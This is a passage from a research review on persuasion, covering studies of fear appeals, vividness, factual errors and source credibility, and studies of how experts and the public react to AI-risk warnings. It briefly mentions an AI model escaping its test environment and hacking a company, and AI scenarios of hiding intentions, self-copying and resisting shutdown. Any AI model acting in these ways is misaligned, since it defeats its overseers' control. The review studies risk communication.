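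The pattern fits Witte's model, but the evidence is weak. The study was not an experiment, and no comparison group watched a version of the film that offered a remedy. About 70% of the tweets were reposts. The link between severity and fatalism may partly reflect the coding, since a tweet such as "I don't think I would survive" expresses both. Lawson and colleagues took the small number of tweets about severity as a sign that viewers did not believe the scenario, but people can believe a scenario without tweeting about its severity.

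They also worried that people who don't believe one over-the-top scenario will discount later, more realistic warnings. This is very close to the worry about AI scenarios and domain experts. The study didn't test whether this happens, because nobody asked the viewers about later warnings.

Wall and Warkentin (2019), in *Perceived argument quality's effect on threat and coping appraisals in fear appeals*, ran a field experiment on messages that use fear to get people to follow information security policies. Their results suggest that people who think a message's arguments are good have more faith in the recommended measure and are more inclined to comply. Argument quality here means quality as the reader perceives it, so a security engineer and an office worker may well judge the same message differently.

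Wall and Warkentin also examined the "realism check", in which researchers ask participants how realistic they found a scenario. They concluded that the usual rules of thumb for using the answers may be misguided and may bias how researchers interpret their results. Bias could arise, for example, if researchers drop everyone who found a scenario unrealistic, because the results would then describe only the people who believed it. In an experiment on domain experts, this would exclude those who object to the scenario, whose reactions matter most.

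Fear may also change how carefully people read. Renaud and Dupuis cite evidence that phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, succeed because frightened people act without deliberating. They ask whether it is reasonable to expect people to read a well-intended fear appeal thoughtfully. Hasty reading would work against an author who wants a virologist to follow the argument.

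### From smokers to specialists

The people in these experiments were mostly young and had no special knowledge of the subject. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, the average age was 23, 145 of the 248 samples were university students, and 202 came from studies about health. The typical message described a scientifically established danger that threatened the reader personally and that the reader could reduce. A warning about AI usually describes a disputed danger to everyone. Of the ten topics in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, the closest to AI risk was the environment or society. Messages on that topic had the weakest effect, 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer.

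Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include one experiment that may bear on readers who know the subject. In Smart and Fejer (1974), frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on non-users (d = −0.05) or users (−0.17), but a frightening message about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66). Most participants had probably heard a good deal about marijuana, but none could have had an opinion about a drug that did not exist. Domain experts reading about their own field are more like the marijuana groups, and most people reading about AI takeover are probably closer to the group that read about the fictional drug. However, this is one experiment from fifty years ago, and it did not involve specialists.

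The experiments also provide little evidence about what readers think of the author. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled effects on attitudes towards the risk or the recommended solution, intentions and behaviour. They could not test whether the source matters because most of the studies gave too little detail about it. In one study that varied the source, Umeh (2012) found an effect of 0.06 for a source with low credibility and 0.25 for one with high credibility. With 134 people in each sample, that difference could easily be chance.

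Many warnings about AI name no step that the reader can take, as Forlini's friend found when she looked for one in Coxon's thread. Witte's model predicts that readers' responses to these warnings will depend on whether they believe the scenario. A virologist who thinks it impossible will stop at the appraisal of the threat, and adding a remedy won't help because she sees nothing to remedy. A reader who believes the scenario but sees nothing to do about it is likely to turn to fear control, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the author is a crank. The meta-analyses suggest that such warnings may still make people a little more worried on average but probably won't change what they do.

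Specialists who call an AI scenario science fiction may be defending themselves against fear or reacting to factual mistakes, among other possible reasons, and an experiment could help to separate these two. Researchers could give each specialist one of four versions of the same scenario, with or without a factual error and with or without an effective countermeasure, and ask them to rate the author's credibility. Including the countermeasure should improve the ratings if specialists are defending themselves against fear, and correcting the error should improve them if they are reacting to mistakes.

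Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that an author who offers a remedy should concentrate on showing that it would work. With AI, the reader's own power to act may matter more than it did in the health experiments, since almost anyone can use a condom but hardly anyone can change how a company trains its models. Domain experts are better placed than most people, because a grid engineer, for example, may be able to strengthen the defences in her own field whatever happens in AI. Unlike the general claim that people could lose control of AI, a blackout scenario that ends with something grid engineers could do gives her a reason to engage. But she can check the countermeasure as easily as the rest of the story, and if it is useless or every grid operator already does it, she has one more reason to doubt the author.

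## Experiments on vivid detail and on factual errors

The experiments on fear varied how alarming a message was and whether it offered a remedy. In experiments on vividness, two groups usually receive much the same argument, but one version adds a photograph, a case history or colourful language. An author faces the same choice between writing that AI could help to cause a pandemic and describing the first patients, the crowded ward and the nurse who stops coming to work. None of these experiments was about AI risk.

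The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that vivid information influences people more than "pallid" information because it attracts attention and is easier to remember. Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all". Researchers have disagreed about it ever since.

### How much vividness adds

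Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations further in the intended direction than pallid ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43), and moved intentions 0.39 further. That is about as large as the effect Tannenbaum and colleagues found for frightening messages. When Blondé and Girandola removed the experiments with extreme results, the effects roughly halved, to 0.17 and 0.22. They described their findings as unchanged because both effects were still clearly above zero.

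Effects on attitudes in individual experiments ranged from −0.46 to 1.82, probably in part because researchers meant different things by "vivid". Blondé and Girandola counted 12 kinds of manipulation, including adding a photograph, replacing abstract words with concrete ones and replacing statistics with one person's story. Personal stories changed intentions more than the other kinds, and concrete wording changed them less. About four-fifths of the experiments used students, and most of the messages were about health or were advertisements.

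Vividness helped less when the topic was unpleasant, as catastrophes are. In the 26 experiments on attitudes whose topics Blondé and Girandola could classify, the effect was 0.41 higher for pleasant topics, such as products for sale, than for unpleasant ones, such as HIV testing. This gap is bigger than the average effect, so vividness probably did little for the unpleasant topics. They found no clear difference for intentions.

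O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compared vividness with 29 other choices an author can make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. They reanalysed existing meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median effect, measured as a correlation (r), was 0.10. Vividness had a slightly larger effect than most, at 0.15, but they took the vividness data from Blondé and Girandola, so this is not an independent check.

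O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect of the same choice would probably fall in a new message. For vividness, the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.44. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one new vivid message in six would persuade people less than its pallid version. The intervals for 28 of the 30 choices included both positive and negative effects, and looking only at particular audiences or kinds of message hardly narrowed them.

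Telling a story made little difference (0.07), and strong language made almost none (0.02). Giving more evidence had an effect of 0.23, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.40, and was one of only two choices whose interval was entirely above zero. The other was a sales technique that briefly confuses people and then rephrases the request. On average, an author would therefore do better to add evidence than vivid detail.

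Vivid writing can also seem more persuasive than it is. In two experiments that Rebecca Collins, Shelley Taylor and colleagues published in 1988, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more than the plain ones did. Writers who test a draft scenario by asking friends whether it is powerful may therefore get a misleading answer. They would learn more by asking their friends what they think about AI before and after reading it.

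### Images that fit the argument and images that don't

*Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* (Frey and Eagly, 1993) reports the clearest case of vividness making a message less persuasive. Students heard recorded messages on two issues, one of which was whether airlines should tell the public about terrorist threats. Some heard the messages as if by chance, so their attention could wander, and others were told to listen carefully. When attention could wander, the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive, although Frey and Eagly had expected it to be more persuasive because it would catch people's interest. Blondé and Girandola put the effect on attitudes at −0.46, based on 171 students. Among students told to listen carefully, vividness made no difference.

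Frey and Eagly thought that the colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors distracted people from the main point. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), suspected that the problem was what the images made people think of. The message argued that airlines should not publicise threats, because publicity would give terrorists what they wanted. Its vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Someone who pictures such a terrorist on their own flight will probably want the airline to tell them about the threat.

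Smith and Shaffer first tested this idea on 45 students who read a message about smoking, alcohol and weight. One version gave only the arguments. A second added images that fitted the theme, such as "bloody, bone-crushing accidents" caused by drunk drivers. A third added images that were just as vivid but had little to do with health, such as reactions slowed to a snail's pace. The students then wrote down all the arguments they could remember, averaging 6.5 after the version with fitting images and 4.2 after either of the others.

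The other experiment used the airline topic and 288 students. Smith and Shaffer wrote a set of strong arguments and a set of weak ones, such as the danger that panicking passengers would be sick on the airport carpet. They presented each set in a plain version, one with fitting images (such as a spotty prankster making hoax calls) and one with ill-fitting images taken largely from Frey and Eagly. Readers who think about a message should agree more with strong arguments than with weak ones, so the gap in agreement indicates how much thought they gave it. The table gives the average agreement on a scale from 1 to 9.

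| Version of the message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, with fitting images | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Vivid, with ill-fitting images | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

Fitting images added 0.74 to agreement with strong arguments but only 0.23 to agreement with weak ones. Ill-fitting images made strong arguments less convincing and weak ones slightly more convincing. The gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments was clearly larger with fitting images than with ill-fitting ones, but across all readers neither gap differed significantly from the gap for the plain version.

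Smith and Shaffer also measured how much each student enjoyed thinking hard. Vividness barely affected the students who enjoyed it, and those students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones in every version of the message. The other students did so when the images fitted the message, but not when the images distracted from it.

Across 31 experiments, Blondé and Girandola found no clear effect of fitting images on attitudes (a difference of 0.09, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.39). This doesn't quite contradict Smith and Shaffer, whose fitting images mainly helped strong arguments, because an average over messages of unknown quality could hide that effect. Still, the claim that fit matters depends mostly on two experiments with students, one of them small.

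A virologist who reads a pandemic scenario because it concerns her field is probably more like the students who listened carefully or enjoyed thinking hard. If so, she will respond to the quality of the arguments and hardly at all to the vividness of the prose. If she scrolls past the same scenario on her phone, she is more like the students whose attention could wander, and she might remember only a lurid image.

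Smith and Shaffer used "fit" to mean that an image suited the message's theme. For a specialist, whether the image suits what she already knows may matter more. The marketing researchers Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, proposed that the effect of vividness depends on what information comes to a person's mind and whether it favours the message. Their earlier experiments, in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, supported this idea.

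A blackout scenario might describe a control room whose screens all go dark at once. Most readers will picture operators who can do nothing. A grid engineer may instead picture her colleagues driving out to substations to work the switches by hand, and the more vivid the description, the more readily she will think of them. The same sentence would then make the scenario more believable to most readers but less believable to her. This is an inference from experiments on students and consumers, but it suggests that an author could easily test a passage by asking a specialist what it brings to mind, as well as whether it contains mistakes.

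### Professional forecasters and a good story

A vivid scenario can mislead knowledgeable people too. In Tversky and Kahneman's Istanbul experiment, forecasters, many of whom had used scenarios in their work, gave a higher average probability estimate for an invasion of Poland plus a diplomatic break than for the break alone.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in Canada similar questions. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. Another group estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and their average answer was 3.1%. The students' error was smaller than the forecasters', but the questions differed, so this does not show that professionals are worse.

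Added detail might have less effect on people who know a subject well. People gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption an average probability of 0.22%, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller than the one for Poland because a fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway. If they were right, a detail adds least for readers who would have thought of it themselves. The forecasters were experts in forecasting, but not necessarily in Soviet policy towards Poland. A specialist in Soviet policy might have thought of an invasion without prompting, and so might have given more consistent answers to the two Poland questions.

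By the same reasoning, a good story about viruses should sway a virologist less than a good story about AI. An account of how an AI system hides its intentions, acquires money and copies itself abroad may supply causes she has never considered. Nobody has tested this on specialists, and the Istanbul result gives reason not to assume that general expertise will protect them.

Tversky and Kahneman did find ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the higher figure for the older men, although every man in that group also belongs to the larger one. Among advanced students who had taken statistics courses, 28% did so. Each of these changes to the question also helped:

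| How the question was asked | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages, with no preparation | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

An author who wants an honest judgement of a scenario could therefore ask a specialist how often each step would happen in 100 comparable cases before asking about the whole story. The students could also compare the two quantities directly, whereas readers of a published scenario usually see only the long version. Training in statistics did not help people in Tversky and Kahneman's tests when they had no second version to compare.

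### What a mistake costs

Detail also gives an author more chances to be wrong, and how much an error damages the author's credibility depends partly on how sure the author sounded. In the theory section's example, a virologist thought an author had a 60% chance of being reliable about AI, and an error in the virology lowered that figure. Suppose that reliable authors are wrong about 5% of the details they state as certain and 30% of those they mark as guesses, while unreliable authors get half their details wrong however sure they sound. If the virologist finds an error in a detail stated as certain, her estimate that the author is reliable falls from 60% to 13%, and her belief in the author's claim about AI falls from 50% to 25%. If the author had marked the detail as a guess, the two figures would fall only to 47% and 41%.

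Hedging gains the author less trust when the detail is right. In this invented example, a correct detail raises trust from 60% to 74% if stated as certain, but only to 68% if stated as a guess. The author gives up those six points to avoid losing another 34 if the detail is wrong.

*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. A mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than if they had been unsure of it. After the mistake was revealed, the less confident witness could seem more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge how well a witness's confidence matches their accuracy. An author who hedges every sentence gives readers no way to judge this, so it would be better to state firmly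 what a specialist has checked and to say which details are guesses.

The experiments are only a rough guide, because witnesses describe things they saw, whereas the author of an AI scenario describes things that have not happened. Labelling a whole scenario "illustrative" may not give the same protection, because a virologist can't tell from the label which details the author is sure of.

In 2005 the journalism researcher Scott Maier reported a survey of people whom American newspapers had used as sources in local stories. They found errors in well over half of the stories, and the more numerous and serious the errors, the less credible they considered the newspaper. These people knew the subject of the story at first hand, so they are more like domain experts reading about their own field than students are. But the errors may not have caused the distrust, because someone who already distrusts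 a newspaper may look harder for mistakes and judge them more severely.

How much a loss of credibility matters depends on the reader. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 sets of data on 4,502 people. In each experiment, one group received a message from a credible source and another from a source without credibility. Researchers measured attitudes at least twice, with the follow-up about two weeks later on average. The table shows how much further the credible source moved people, in standard deviations.

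| Readers | Straight after the message | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Credibility mattered most to people who had neither an opinion nor much knowledge. Among people who already had an opinion, its effect differed so little between more and less knowledgeable readers that the difference could be chance. Kumkale and colleagues had coders infer participants' knowledge from the topic and the researchers' descriptions, without anyone measuring it. They also inferred whether people had an opinion, assuming for example that they had one on gun control but not on a fictitious product.

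A virologist belongs near the bottom of this table for the claims about viruses and perhaps at the top for the claims about AI, so an error in the virology can most reduce her trust in the AI claims, which she cannot check. If she already has a firm view of AI risk, as many people do after the publicity around Coxon's resignation, the author's credibility, whether high or low, will probably matter less, judging by the table.

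Low credibility may also act as a warning that makes readers guard their beliefs and disrupts their learning, according to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a paper on how people revise their beliefs. An early mistake might therefore hurt an author's case more than a late one, because more of the argument is still to come. Authors often open with the vivid scene and leave the argument for later, which puts the details that a specialist can check at the start.

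The effect of credibility faded over the following weeks. Among people with no opinion and little knowledge, it fell from 0.75 to 0.35, while the effect of messages with no named source hardly changed. So a virologist who distrusts an author today might still remember a sound argument about AI a month later and care less who made it. But these experiments created low credibility by telling people who the source was, not by including a mistake for them to find. She may well remember a mistake about viruses for much longer than she remembers the author's name.

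## Before-and-after studies and surveys of AI risk arguments

The experiments on fear, vividness and error used messages about subjects such as smoking, vaccines and airline security. Since 2022 researchers have also tested warnings about AI, usually by asking people how worried they are before and after they read or hear one. A few of these studies recruited AI experts, and the rest recruited members of the public.

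### Newcomers and experts at the same talk

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The institute has long warned about advanced AI. Soares summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments and common questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

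Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what 89 listeners thought before and after. Each listener picked one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates went up for 29 people, went down for 6 and stayed the same for 54. People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

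| How much the listener had heard before | Listeners | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one listener who had heard nothing at all.

The ten experts in the bottom row are too few to show that experts see through the argument. Only two of them changed their answer, both downward. If a change is equally likely to go either way, two changes will both go down one time in four, which gives the p-value of 0.25. The experts may not even differ from the people who had heard a great deal. If 22% of all such experts would move up after a talk like this, nobody in a group of ten would do so about 8% of the time.

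Experts also had less to learn from the talk. Someone who has read the arguments has already factored them into her estimate, so hearing them again shouldn't change it much, whether she finds them good or bad. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values. That may be right, but the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

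Listeners also reported their own "expert level" after the talk. It referred to how much they knew about arguments that AI could be an existential risk, not to their knowledge of biology, politics or power grids. A virologist who had never followed the AI debate would have belonged near the top of the table, among the people who moved up most.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same statement in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been more likely to skip the second. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Everyone heard the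 same talk, so it is impossible to tell whether a concrete story, a general argument or Soares's manner persuaded them.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes a survey of 500 Americans and Dutch people who read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

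Such warnings don't always raise estimates. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes surveys that asked Americans for a probability before and after they read one of eleven short texts, including a control. In the first survey, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. A reader who commented on the results noted that adding counterarguments had reversed the effect, and proposed following each counterargument with a reply. That is roughly what happened at Harvard, where Soares was on stage to answer. A virologist reading a pandemic scenario alone will think of counterarguments that the author isn't there to answer.

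### What AI experts disliked

AI experts are the readers who can check the details of a story about how AI systems develop and escape control. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three leading conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Each researcher rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

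The researchers' favourite was a set of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI systems that seek power. In general, they preferred technical material by people in their own field. They repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, too much emphasis on fear or existential risk, and too little empirical evidence.

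These complaints may reflect the researchers' dislike of the claim about existential risk as well as the style. Commenters on Gates and Burns' post pointed out that the better-liked pieces tended to say less about existential risk, so an author who followed the complaints as style advice might win approval by leaving out the warning. Gates and Burns did not ask whether any piece had changed anyone's mind. All the researchers also went through the pieces in a set order, so an early one may have affected their view of the rest.

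Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did ask about changes of mind. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, of whom 111 took part, and gave each of them one of four texts at random:

- an essay by Stuart Russell, an author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals
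- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that warns mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline

The participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Most of the statements were common objections to worrying about AI. Beforehand, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 42% that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs". Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

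Reading did not significantly change people's agreement with any of the objections, including those about the technology itself, such as the one about turning AI systems off. Afterward, slightly fewer people thought the risks were overstated and slightly more thought researchers should be concerned, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The vivid scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article.

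The study was too small to rule out an effect of ordinary size. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of frightening messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis. Asking each person twice makes the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to reliably detect an effect of that average size.

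Participants rated Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing. Vividness is only one possible explanation, since the texts also differed in author, age and subject, and AI experts may simply trust Russell. The same essay had ranked only fourth or fifth of eight among the researchers in Gates and Burns's study, where the other texts included several written for a machine-learning audience.

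In written comments, one participant dismissed a text as lacking evidence and being "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected that its author had extended a trend line on a graph and assumed that nothing would ever flatten it. The second complaint is much more damaging to a forecast than to a story that only tries to show what is possible.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of the participants knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason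 to learn these terms, so worry may lead to familiarity instead of the other way round.

Specialists in other fields may also see vivid stories as a distraction from the argument. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), researchers interviewed experts about the stories people tell about AI. An academic in the arts and humanities said that the vivid pictures in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but the danger that is easiest to talk about is not necessarily the greatest.

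### Concrete dangers and abstract warnings

Message tests on the public come closer to comparing a concrete AI catastrophe with an abstract warning, though none makes exactly that comparison. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four one-sentence messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a more concrete catastrophe than extinction, ranked in between.

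Those results are consistent with the view that people respond to dangers they can picture, but the themes differed in far more than concreteness. A message about jobs, for example, concerns something that may happen to the reader next year. One of the least successful messages was a very short story about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real, and it lowered the average for mental health. The test also made people choose between messages, so it measured which ones they preferred, not whether any of them changed a belief or made its author more credible. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death, but acknowledge that nobody has tested that explanation directly for AI.

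A real event can persuade people who are unmoved by warnings about a hypothetical one. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the consultancy Engagious ran with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Participants used a dial to register their reactions to a script as they listened. The first script supported its warning of future catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described how OpenAI's model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. People who had seemed likely to dismiss the catastrophe as fearmongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified.

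Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Participants in the second round also brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, perhaps because the new script openly said that the danger sounded like science fiction, but they still took the danger seriously.

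In Tabi Ward and colleagues' *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim and half gave statistics about many. All of them raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it very slightly more (by 0.06 on the study's measure), apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one not based on a real news report. This is slightly at odds with the focus groups, though a reader who sees only one story has no true story to compare with the invented one.

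None of these studies measured what people thought of the source. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that did, from a master's dissertation at Oxford, with 1,200 American participants. A control group read nothing about AI risk, and three other groups read a frightening article, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and 9% of its readers rated the existential risk as extremely high, against 2% of the control group. But readers also found it less credible, which limited its effect on perceived risk.

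A warning can therefore make people more worried but less trusting of its author. The hopeful article seemed to win the most support for regulation, although its small lead over the other two could be due to chance. Johanna attributes its success partly to readers finding it more credible and thinking regulation would work, which fits the finding that fear appeals work better with efficacy information. However, the dissertation used only one article of each kind, and Johanna urges caution about the results because the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also did not vary factual accuracy, so it cannot show how factual errors would have affected readers' responses.

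Adding a date is one of the easiest ways to make a warning specific, but it may achieve little. UC Merced describes an experiment from March 2024 in which Anil Menon and a colleague told some people that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than the others. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are stubborn. The experiment was about jobs, not catastrophe, but if the result carries over, dating each step of a scenario gives specialists more to object to and makes readers very little more alarmed.

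Even a very good scenario would leave some objections unanswered. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of the public rejected a one-sentence warning that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those who rejected it, 36% said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. A detailed story of how AI kills everyone would not address their objection, because they were not asking how it could happen.

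One small experiment did randomise people to read about a concrete AI crisis or nothing. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot in which 42 readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chance of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first read about a national conflict driven by AI, which may have raised their estimates. With about 21 people in each group, the result is little more than a reason to repeat the experiment.

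### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Specialists in discrimination, misinformation or labour markets object instead that extinction stories distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

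Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no drop in the larger third experiment (+0.11). Whatever headlines people saw, they thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

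This is fairly good evidence against the distraction worry among the public, at least immediately after people read a few headlines. Years of coverage could still change which harms newspapers and governments pay attention to. The experiments provide less evidence about stories, since five headlines contain no sequence of steps for a reader to follow or a specialist to dispute.

Longer stories can make a remote danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to help people write about their own lives in a possible future. After a participant answers questions about their circumstances, the system writes an opening and suggests short continuations that the participant can accept or ignore. In two randomised experiments, people wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, or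 about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their everyday lives. Other groups read an expert-written story on the same general topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations.

| Topic | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
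| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Making a danger feel close did not reliably change what people wanted to do about it. The personal story shifted support for satellite security considerably but barely changed support for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellite security because it divides people less than science funding does. AI risk now divides people considerably, so the science funding result may better predict how they would respond to a personal story about AI.

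Familiarity mattered here as it did at Harvard, and these experiments had proper comparison groups. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert-written one, while among the rest it made practically no difference. In the satellite experiment, the effects also looked larger among people who knew less, but the difference was clear only when compared with unrelated writing. Specialists in satellite security would presumably change their views less than anyone in either group, although the experiments relied on people's ratings of their own familiarity.

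Neither experiment concerned an AI catastrophe, but one feature of the method might suit specialists. A grid engineer who wrote about a blackout in her own control room would supply the details herself and could reject any suggestion she knew to be wrong. The story would then contain fewer of an outsider's mistakes, though she might well end it with her colleagues restoring power.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

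No published study appears to have randomly assigned domain experts to read an AI scenario with or without factual errors and measured how the errors affected their trust in the author and their belief in the AI risk argument. Field randomised which texts AI experts read but did not control the texts' accuracy. Johanna measured credibility, but among the public and for articles that differed in tone. The studies in which specialists assess scenarios or forecast the chance of catastrophe are not designed to vary the errors.

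The experiment would need at least two professions, say virologists and grid engineers. Each participant would read the same short case for AI risk, and most would also read a scenario about a pandemic or a blackout. The versions would be:

- the AI risk argument with no scenario
- the argument with a scenario that independent specialists have checked
- the same scenario with one incidental mistake, such as the wrong agency leading the response
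- the same scenario with a mistake in a step that the catastrophe depends on, such as assuming that grid operators cannot work switches by hand

Half the virologists and half the engineers would read about the pandemic, and the rest would read about the blackout. If a mistake about the grid lowers the author's credibility among engineers but not among virologists, the damage comes from specialists noticing the mistake rather than from another flaw in the revised text. The mistakes could all concern public institutions or the response to the disaster, so the experimenters would not have to print anything dangerous.

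Participants would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after reading, and rate the author's competence and trustworthiness separately. At the end, the researchers would ask participants whether they had noticed a mistake, and how often they would expect someone who knows AI well to make it. Answers to the second question would replace the invented number in the theory section's example. The researchers could also check whether specialists who expect fewer such mistakes lose more trust in the author.

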